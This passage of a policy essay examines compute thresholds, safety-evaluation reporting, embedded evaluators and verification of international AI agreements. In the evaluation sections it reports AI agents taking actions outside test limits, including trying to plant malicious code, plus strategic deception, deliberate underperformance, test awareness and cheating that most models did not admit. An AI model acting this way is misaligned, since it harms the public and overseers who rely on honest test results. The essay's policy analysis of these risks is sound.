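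They would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text written by another model, because developers can reuse the data to train other models. Yet they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model. Counting this compute can determine whether the Act covers a model. Suppose Larkspur trains a small model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that its 400-billion-parameter model wrote all the text. Writing the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Including that raises the small model's total from less than half the European threshold to well over it.

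This example is also a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Erben and colleagues would count the teacher's compute if the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but not if it learns from ordinary text the teacher generates. This distinction is reasonable for accounting but odd for safety, since the teacher does much the same amount of computing in both cases. The compute that originally trained the teacher isn't counted in either case. A developer that distils a rival's model over the internet couldn't count the teacher's compute anyway, because it has no access to the rival's hardware and usually doesn't know the model's size.

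Developers who follow the leaders therefore tend to declare less compute for the same capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. Distillation is only one of the ways it follows. An American negotiator would have good reason to want the teacher model's compute included in the declared total, and a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to want it left out.

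Failed runs are simpler to count. Erben and colleagues would exclude experiments and abandoned versions because they contribute nothing to the final parameters. By the same logic, if Larkspur's run goes wrong on day 40 and it restarts from a copy saved on day 30, only the first 30 of those 40 days count. The hardware logs will record all 40, so Larkspur has to subtract the other ten, and an inspector has to either trust or investigate every such subtraction.

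Combining models creates a loophole. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its compute could be counted as the sum, 10²⁶, or as that of the largest component, 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues propose using the largest component, because capabilities don't add up the way compute does. They admit that developers could use this rule to hide compute. Ten components of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would stay under the European threshold of 10²⁵, although the developer had used 9 × 10²⁵ in total.

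The compute for a run spread over several sites, like the one Larkspur split between State A and State B, can be counted by adding up what each site used. The data centre operators may not know that they are all training the same model, so Larkspur has to report the total. Some developers also keep training a model after release instead of starting afresh, so an agreement should say whether the count carries over from one version to the next. If it restarts with every update, a developer could stay below any threshold by updating often.

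### Does compute still pick out the riskiest models?

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend a compute threshold only as a first filter, one that spares small companies and universities because they use too little compute to come under the rules. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting text.

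In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In many cases it used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says the figures include reinforcement learning and calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute.

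A commenter on that post thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that exceeded 10²⁶. The same commenter had earlier guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the first Opus 4 models but now thinks some of the Opus models were under 10²⁶. Governments have to rely on outside estimates like these when developers aren't required to report their compute.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more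 efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that covers more of its own models, though established companies can also bear such duties more easily than new ones.

Better algorithms will make the problem worse. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, then:

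- after one year it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP;
- after two years it takes 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today drops below the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. One that takes 5 × 10²⁵, which may be a more accurate figure for some frontier models, drops below it in 11. These are averages, and the two-year figure is less certain than the one-year figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique might make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times. Some of the gains that reduced a capability's compute requirement may therefore shrink as it moves down to smaller runs. Even if efficiency improved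 only threefold a year, the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would pass below 10²⁵ in 25 months, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate.

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶. They expected hundreds of models to exceed 10²⁵ by 2026, although their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007, and they doubted that regulators could examine so many. They wanted a threshold that picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whereas Anthropic wants one that covers models capable of catastrophic harm. In 2023 a single threshold could serve both purposes. Now, picking out the most advanced models requires raising the threshold as the leading developers' training runs grow, while covering the dangerous ones requires lowering it as dangerous capabilities require less compute.

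The choice of threshold therefore depends mainly on whether old capabilities stay dangerous. Erben and colleagues note that society may adapt, for instance because defenders have better models by the time attackers get today's. This is plausible for some cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws. It is less plausible for biological weapons, since a better chatbot doesn't give a country vaccines or hospital beds. An agreement aimed mainly at biological risk therefore can't rely on a threshold that only rises with the frontier.

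For now, 10²⁵ is a much better reporting threshold than 10²⁶ for a regime meant to track frontier models, but it won't stay adequate for long on its own.

### The alternatives, and whom they would cover

Governments could use a different trigger or add one. Most developers keep their compute secret, so the table gives only rough estimates of whom each trigger would cover. The two-year column assumes that efficiency keeps improving quickly.

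| Trigger | Covers now | Covers in two years | How equal it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | A few very large models, probably mostly American | The largest American and Chinese runs | The leaders carry the duties; efficient followers escape |
| **10²⁵ FLOP** | Large American developers, some Chinese and European ones | Developers in more countries, but not everyone with today's frontier capabilities | Newcomers report models weaker than the leaders' |
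| **Tested capability** | American developers first, Chinese ones within months | Anyone who matches today's frontier, including small developers | Equal danger brings equal duties, if states accept the tests |
| **Cost of a run** | Similar to a compute threshold | Fewer of the developers who matter | Favours countries with cheap or subsidised computing |
| **Company size** | Large American companies, some Chinese groups | Much the same companies | State laboratories and start-ups escape |
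| **A tenth of the largest run** | American developers and probably the best Chinese ones | The same two countries, unless others catch up | Always covers the leader, but the leader moves the line |

A capability threshold is the most direct kind. Anthropic (2026), which recommends a compute threshold of 10²⁵, says it may make sense to add one based on capability as dangerous models get cheaper to train. The great weakness of a capability threshold is that it gives regulators little or no advance notice, because Larkspur can estimate its compute before training but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It also shifts the dispute from how to count compute to which tests to use, and states that had no part in writing the tests may see little reason to accept them.

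Pretraining loss might offer a way round this. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported that the company's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, a change that a regulator would want to know about.

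Pretraining loss has serious problems as a legal trigger, however. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a worse loss of 0.902 and scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also cheat by making a capable model with a poor loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably be bad at predicting normal text. And OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so no foreign government could repeat the measurement. Pachocki concedes that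 comparing companies is difficult and that reasoning adds capability which the loss doesn't reflect.

A cost threshold has a partial precedent in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models that took both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, with lower limits of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million for fine-tuning. Money is a poor unit for an international agreement because states can supply computing below the market price and exchange rates move. Cost also falls as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that costs $100 million now will cost $17 million after one year and $2.8 million after two, before any saving from cheaper chips.

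Company-size thresholds are based on a developer's annual revenue or spending instead of a single run. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Anthropic's 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million, kept the $1 billion spending figure but counted only AI research, and also required the developer to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, all American, as other companies the framework would probably cover. This list may understate the framework's reach. Alibaba promised in 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. That investment would easily meet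 the 2025 test, which included capital spending, but wouldn't by itself meet the 2026 test.

A developer's size is a better guide to whether it can afford the reporting paperwork than to whether it is dangerous. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A $1 billion threshold for that spending would have missed Anthropic in 2023, when it was already a leading developer, and Anthropic now spends that much in about nine days. A revenue threshold could miss a state laboratory, which may have no revenue. An agreement that covered American companies but not another country's government laboratories would be hard to defend in Washington.

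The way a rule combines its triggers may matter as much as the triggers themselves. Anthropic's version applies only above both a compute and a size threshold, so a developer can avoid it by staying under either one. The EU's rule effectively needs only one trigger, because the Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. A 2024 draft law by Chinese scholars, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, would have considered compute, parameters or scale of use. The draft shows that the idea of a compute threshold has some place in Chinese legal debate, though not that Beijing would accept one. For an international regime, a rule triggered by either compute or capability seems better, because a compute threshold gives notice before training and a capability threshold covers models that needed less compute.

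The remaining option is a threshold relative to the leader, and Erben and colleagues mention a tenth of the largest known run as one possibility. State B might like this because the rule would always apply to State A's newest models and never become a fixed ceiling that State A has already passed. But it only works for close competitors. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, while the leader's largest run grows four- to fivefold, as the largest runs did from 2018 to 2024, a developer a little over eight months behind needs less than a tenth of the leader's compute. Chinese developers, at six to seven months behind, would be just inside the rule. One that fell a year behind would be outside it, even with a model as capable as the one the leader had to report a year earlier.

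The leader could also influence the threshold through what it discloses. If State A's largest company announces a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and Larkspur no longer has to report. If it keeps the run secret, the threshold stays low and more foreign developers have to report. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that keeps the threshold under review, and Anthropic would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. Such reviews are routine within one country, but between countries every revision changes whose developers must report, so the parties would have to agree in advance on who can revise the threshold and on what evidence.

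## Reporting safety evaluation results that another state can believe

A model's score on a test for dangerous abilities depends on what the testers did as well as on the model. Two teams can therefore test the same model and get different scores without either making a mistake, and their scores can differ by far more than two counts of the model's training compute would. A foreign government that receives only the score can't tell how much of it is due to the model and how much to the testing.

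### Why one model gets many scores

Testers first have to choose the tasks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team could explore them all.

The same tasks can give different scores depending on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. A model may fail with a badly worded prompt but succeed with a better one, more time to reason, a few more attempts or a tool such as a web browser. Weak elicitation therefore makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers can also make it look more capable than it is by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later score. To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced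 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of government testing bodies, suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that testers tune on 70–80% of the questions and take the final score from others they haven't looked at. The hosting company can also affect scores, because some hosts compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can weaken it.

Whether a model's safeguards, meaning its built-in protections, are on or off makes a large difference to a safety evaluation. A Xinhua report, *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models. In ten runs, AI agents took 19 actions clearly outside the test's limits, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The testers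 had opened internet access and switched off some safeguards to find the models' maximum abilities. Anthropic replied that the set-up didn't represent any model it had in service, and OpenAI replied that it didn't reflect ordinary use. Both replies are compatible with the institute's findings, and they would reassure a government worried about the public version, but not one worried about somebody stealing the weights and removing the safeguards.

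Developers also tend to have models tested before they finish them. Apollo Research, a London evaluator, lists its assessments in *Scheming research*, including tests of a "near-final" version of GPT-5.4 and an early version of Claude Opus 4. The early Opus used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, but this doesn't establish how the released version behaves. OpenAI drew criticism for running some safety tests only on near-final versions of its o1 model. In CNBC's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems says the later changes were too small to matter but concedes that the company could have explained the difference better.

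The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed, and observed the highest rate of test awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Models also cheat, for instance by looking up the answers. All five frontier models that the British institute checked for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Test scores can therefore understate or overstate a model's abilities.

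### Two honest teams, one model

Suppose an agreement classifies a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of 100 set hacking tasks. Larkspur's new model always solves 20 of them, solves another 40 on one try in five, and never solves the remaining 40. Institutes in State A and State B both test it.

State A's team wants to know what a member of the public could do with the model, so it leaves the safeguards on and gives the model one try at each task. The model would solve 20 + (0.2 × 40) = 28 tasks without safeguards, but the safeguards make it refuse a quarter of all tasks, spread evenly, so the team reports 21.

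State B's team assumes a patient attacker. It has Larkspur switch the safeguards off, allows ten tries at each task and counts a task as solved if any try succeeds. The chance of failing a middling task ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the model solves about 89% of those 40 tasks. The team reports 20 + (0.89 × 40), or about 56.

State B may now suspect State A of a cover-up, and State A may suspect State B of a smear. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada in a series by members of the network, recommends that almost every result come with a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. For a score of 83 out of 100, the 95% interval runs from 74 to 89. The same calculation gives 14 to 30 for State A's result and 46 to 65 for State B's. These two ranges don't overlap,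 so luck doesn't explain the difference. But State B's range includes scores below 50, so even its own test leaves some doubt about whether the model is above the threshold.

Full records would settle the dispute. If State B's team counts only the first try at each task, its score drops to about 28. If it also leaves out the tasks that the model refused for State A, its score drops to about 21. The teams therefore disagree only about whom to worry about, which the agreement should have specified. State B's method is better for a rule about catastrophic misuse, since serious attackers try more than once. An agreement could still require both figures, because the gap between them gives some idea of how much protection the safeguards add.

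### What the report has to contain

The Canadian ministry and the network ask evaluators for much the same things. To interpret a result, an outsider needs:

- the question the test was meant to answer, and the kind of user or attacker it represents;
- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and how it differs from the version on sale;
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them;
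- the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and number of tries, including settings that the testers tried and dropped;
- where the tasks came from, how many there were, in which languages, and whether the model could have seen them in training;
- the scoring rule, who or what did the grading, and how far people checked an automated grader;
- the score with its confidence interval, and a human score for comparison if there is one;
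- signs of cheating, refusals and test awareness;
- who paid the evaluators, and their ties to the developer.

To repeat the test, a foreign state also needs the questions, the code and access to the same version of the model, and few developers will provide all three. Complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs are a reasonable substitute, because another team can regrade them without access to the model, as in the Larkspur example.

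The network's guidance mainly covers automated tests of ability, such as question sets marked by computer. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how a model tends to behave, as well as trials that measure how much a model helps people, like Larkspur's experiment with biology students. Much of the advice also applies to AI agents, but the ten governments have agreed least about the most important tests for a treaty on catastrophic risk.

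### What to share, with whom and when

At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before and during training as appropriate. They also promised to publish what they safely could and give the rest to trusted parties such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could share. Before a training run, a company could give its expected dates, compute and capability level, a description of the data, the location of the cluster and its security measures. It could also explain how it will watch for surprises during training, who will test the model and how many weeks they will have.

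An early report lets governments and testers prepare. Readers can also check it without an inspection. The length of a training run, its compute, the amount of data and the expected capability should be consistent with each other, and if they aren't, readers can ask why. After training, they can compare the tests the company promised with those it carried out.

Companies may object that disclosing dates and compute reveals their costs and release plans to competitors. Belfield answers that companies already hold all this information, so reporting it takes little work, and that they can give anything too sensitive to publish to their home government alone. That works well inside State A, but State B is not a trusted party and would not see the sensitive information.

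*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a division of information that would work better between states. Developers would give details of training runs, including compute and design, only to governments. They would also share test results, incidents, near misses and safety measures with independent experts and with other developers who contribute reports of their own. States could copy this by exchanging risk information and keeping design details within their own borders. The two kinds of information overlap, however, because a method for controlling a model may also make it more useful. Sharing only with states that contribute reports would also exclude countries that have no frontier developer and so nothing to contribute, although the same models can harm them.

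Some results are dangerous to share. A test of biological weapons knowledge may contain correct answers, and a report on how testers defeated a model's safeguards could show others how to do the same. The Canadian ministry would give such material only to vetted recipients who need it. Others would get a description of how the testers built and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. The ministry would also withhold a large part of any test, because developers may otherwise train on the questions, deliberately or not.

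Reporting is also harder between rivals, because if State A reports that Larkspur's model is unusually good at one step of making a pathogen, State B's intelligence service learns that the model is worth stealing. State A could reasonably send the score, the method and the safety measures taken, and leave the transcripts with the evaluator.

### Who runs the test

Developers know their models best and can test them at any stage, but they also gain most from a reassuring result. A national institute can use secret tests and call on the state's weapons experts, but a rival government sees it as part of the other side. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, can see internal records that neither state's institute may ever get. A joint team from both states could have resolved the 21 and the 56 quickly, but only if the developer had let foreign officials in.

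Embedding, previously only promised, began this autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. In the lowest tier, evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish, so the company can delay or stop a report. In the upper two, they don't need approval, but Anthropic can require redactions. Evaluators can dispute these publicly without revealing what was removed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. METR staff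 who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Under the terms in its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The blogger thezvi quotes the individual terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

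| Evaluator | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; narrow redactions |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
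| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Redactions and delays possible |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing public on models used only internally |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. A similar rule would be useful in an international agreement because it shows readers where evidence is missing.

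The access OpenAI is giving falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. thezvi also points out that none of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

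Time also limits what investigators can check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a third researcher had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the strongest so far, but a foreign government could still object that the company chose its own examiner. Redactions are the easier problem. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the report and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. An evaluator acceptable to two states could do the same for both, so neither would have to trust the other's account of what was redacted.

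### Joint testing, and languages other than English

National institutes have practised testing on models that involve fewer secrets. The United States, Britain and Singapore led a first trial in November 2024, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented as a proof of concept. Singapore led a later exercise in which institutes tested the safeguards of two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists participants from every member of the network except the United States. The participants used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked its scoring.

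*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that results for the two models in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. The models sometimes responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions. A grader who looks only for a refusal could easily mark such an answer as safe.

A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). These exercises have produced shared methods, including a list of agreed practices in February 2026, but they haven't shown that rivals can test a secret model together. China isn't a member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI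 Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation.

The language results matter to countries that will use frontier models without building them. A paper from the UN's scientific panel on AI stresses the value of testing in local languages, and panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. Agents show a similar weakness. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a test of everyday agent tasks from English into ten languages and ran seven agents on it, with three tries per task. Every agent scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower outside English, and larger models didn't close the gap. Machine translation, which experts only partly checked,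 may account for some of the gap.

A model's safeguards may be weaker in languages it handles less well, so weaker performance in a language doesn't make the model safer there. Evaluators should therefore measure dangerous abilities in the language the model handles best, usually English, because an attacker can use that language too. They should test safeguards in every language in which people will use the model. Kenya's government, for example, can learn little from good English test results about how well the safeguards will work in Kiswahili.

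Kenya took part in the multilingual exercise, but it did not choose the models or the measures, and it worked on results from Singapore's platform. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record that Kenya had a right to repeat the test. If its government doubted the findings, it could download the two open models and test them again, but it would need the developer's permission to do the same with a closed frontier model.

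### Proving that a stated test was run on a stated model

Suppose State B has written a secret test, and Larkspur won't let anyone copy its model. Cryptography and special hardware offer a way to run one on the other:

1. Larkspur puts the file of its model's weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same one. Larkspur sends the fingerprint to State B.
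2. State B fingerprints a file with its questions, grading program and settings, including the number of tries, and sends that to Larkspur.
3. Both sides load their encrypted files into a computer whose processors keep the contents of memory hidden, even from the computer's owner. They first inspect the program that will manage the run, because it could otherwise smuggle out the weights or the questions.
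4. The computer runs the test and releases only the score. With it comes a statement listing the fingerprints of the model, the test and the managing program, which the processor signs with a secret key built into it.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the chipmaker's public key.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the processor. It is a mathematical proof that a computation gave a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the inputs. Producing one takes many times more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for frontier models.

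Even with the signed statement, Larkspur could have submitted an older or deliberately weakened model, so State B also needs evidence that the fingerprint matches the model in service. That evidence wouldn't reveal a stronger model that Larkspur keeps for internal use. Larkspur might also have trained its model on questions similar to those in the test, or run other tests and not reported the results. State B has to trust the hardware too. Most suitable processors come from American companies, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on such processors when they had physical access to the machines.

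The statement also doesn't show that the test was any good. Eliciting a model's full ability takes repeated adjustment, and a sealed run allows State B little or none. If the model scores 56, State B knows that the model can do at least that well, unless the model cheated, but a score of 21 may be due to a poor prompt or to the model recognising the test. A high score in a sealed run is therefore better evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, and developers will mostly want to prove low scores.

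Sealing the run also hides the transcripts, which the International Network tells evaluators to read for signs that the model cheated or recognized it was being tested. An AI scanner inside the sealed computer could read them instead, but the network wants people to check such scanners against a sample of transcripts. So someone both sides trust would have to read at least a few, probably on Larkspur's premises and without taking notes away.

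## Checking declarations, and what each check reveals

Suppose Larkspur declares that it trained its 400-billion-parameter model with 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using 20,000 chips for 60 days. State B wants to know whether this is true and whether Larkspur trained anything else. Baker and colleagues break these two concerns into four questions, which need different evidence:

- Did the declared run happen as described?
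- Do the model, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large job?
- Are there large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the state will build a hidden one, and the regime's effective detection rate will be about 30%.

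### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each layer could in principle be enough to answer all four questions, so if one failed, the others could still be enough.

| Layer | Checking a declared run | Finding undeclared computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Chips sign records of the code, data and models they ran | Chips refuse work that nobody has approved | Hackers may break the chips, and the other side may have made them |
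| **Network taps** | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Unexplained traffic at known sites; chip tracking for hidden ones | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Analog sensors** | Trusted computers re-run samples of the work | Unexplained power use at known sites; chip tracking for hidden ones | Measurements are imprecise |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report false declarations | Staff report secret runs or sites | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
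| **Staff interviews** | Answers contradict the declaration | Answers contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | Agencies compare declarations with what they know | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Other states can't easily check the findings |

If a secret run has an even chance of getting past each of three independent layers, its chance of getting past all three is 0.5³, or 12.5%. Real layers are less independent, since one small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three layers that depend on people. But tampering with chips or sensors also takes people, who may talk.

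Baker and colleagues think states could start using the human layers fairly soon, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. They treat satellite images and site inspections as supplements because a determined state could evade them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give inspections a larger role and argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Their approach is more practical for an agreement signed soon, but it would make the first version of the regime the most intrusive.

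*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need little or no access, the inspected state's permission, or special rules about hardware. Governments will generally object more strongly to methods that need more access.

### Satellite images and electricity

Analysts can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

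A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could still reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 289 days if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Ten such sites could do it together in a month if the distance between them didn't reduce their efficiency. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state actively hiding its facilities might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be better at finding them than the public research suggests.

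Obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of a utility or government. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found no published study of how often power data would raise false alarms about training.

Electricity is more useful for checking a declared run. At about one kilowatt per chip, Larkspur's 20,000 chips should use roughly 29 gigawatt-hours in 60 days, so a meter reading of 50 gigawatt-hours would need explaining. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an energy-based estimate with the developer's own compute figures, and give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible one. That tolerance is too generous for this purpose, since Larkspur could stay within it while declaring 4 × 10²⁴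 FLOP, well below the European threshold.

Satellite images reveal little that a major power couldn't already learn for itself. Detailed electricity records are more sensitive, because they show when a country's data centres are busiest and how quickly it is adding capacity.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. Owners would declare their chips, inspectors would count them, and a registry would follow new ones from the factory. There are few factories to watch, because TSMC has a near-monopoly on the processors and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

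Chips already sold are the main difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. One actor controlling all of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, but the first inventory would have to establish that. If the registry then recorded every new chip, hidden stocks could not grow.

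Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers software versions possible in the near term. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine can then answer in its place.

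A complete inventory reveals a country's computing capacity and suppliers. Location checks also create suspicion that the chip's maker is tracking its customers, a concern Chinese regulators raised about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

### Notice before training, confirmed by the compute provider

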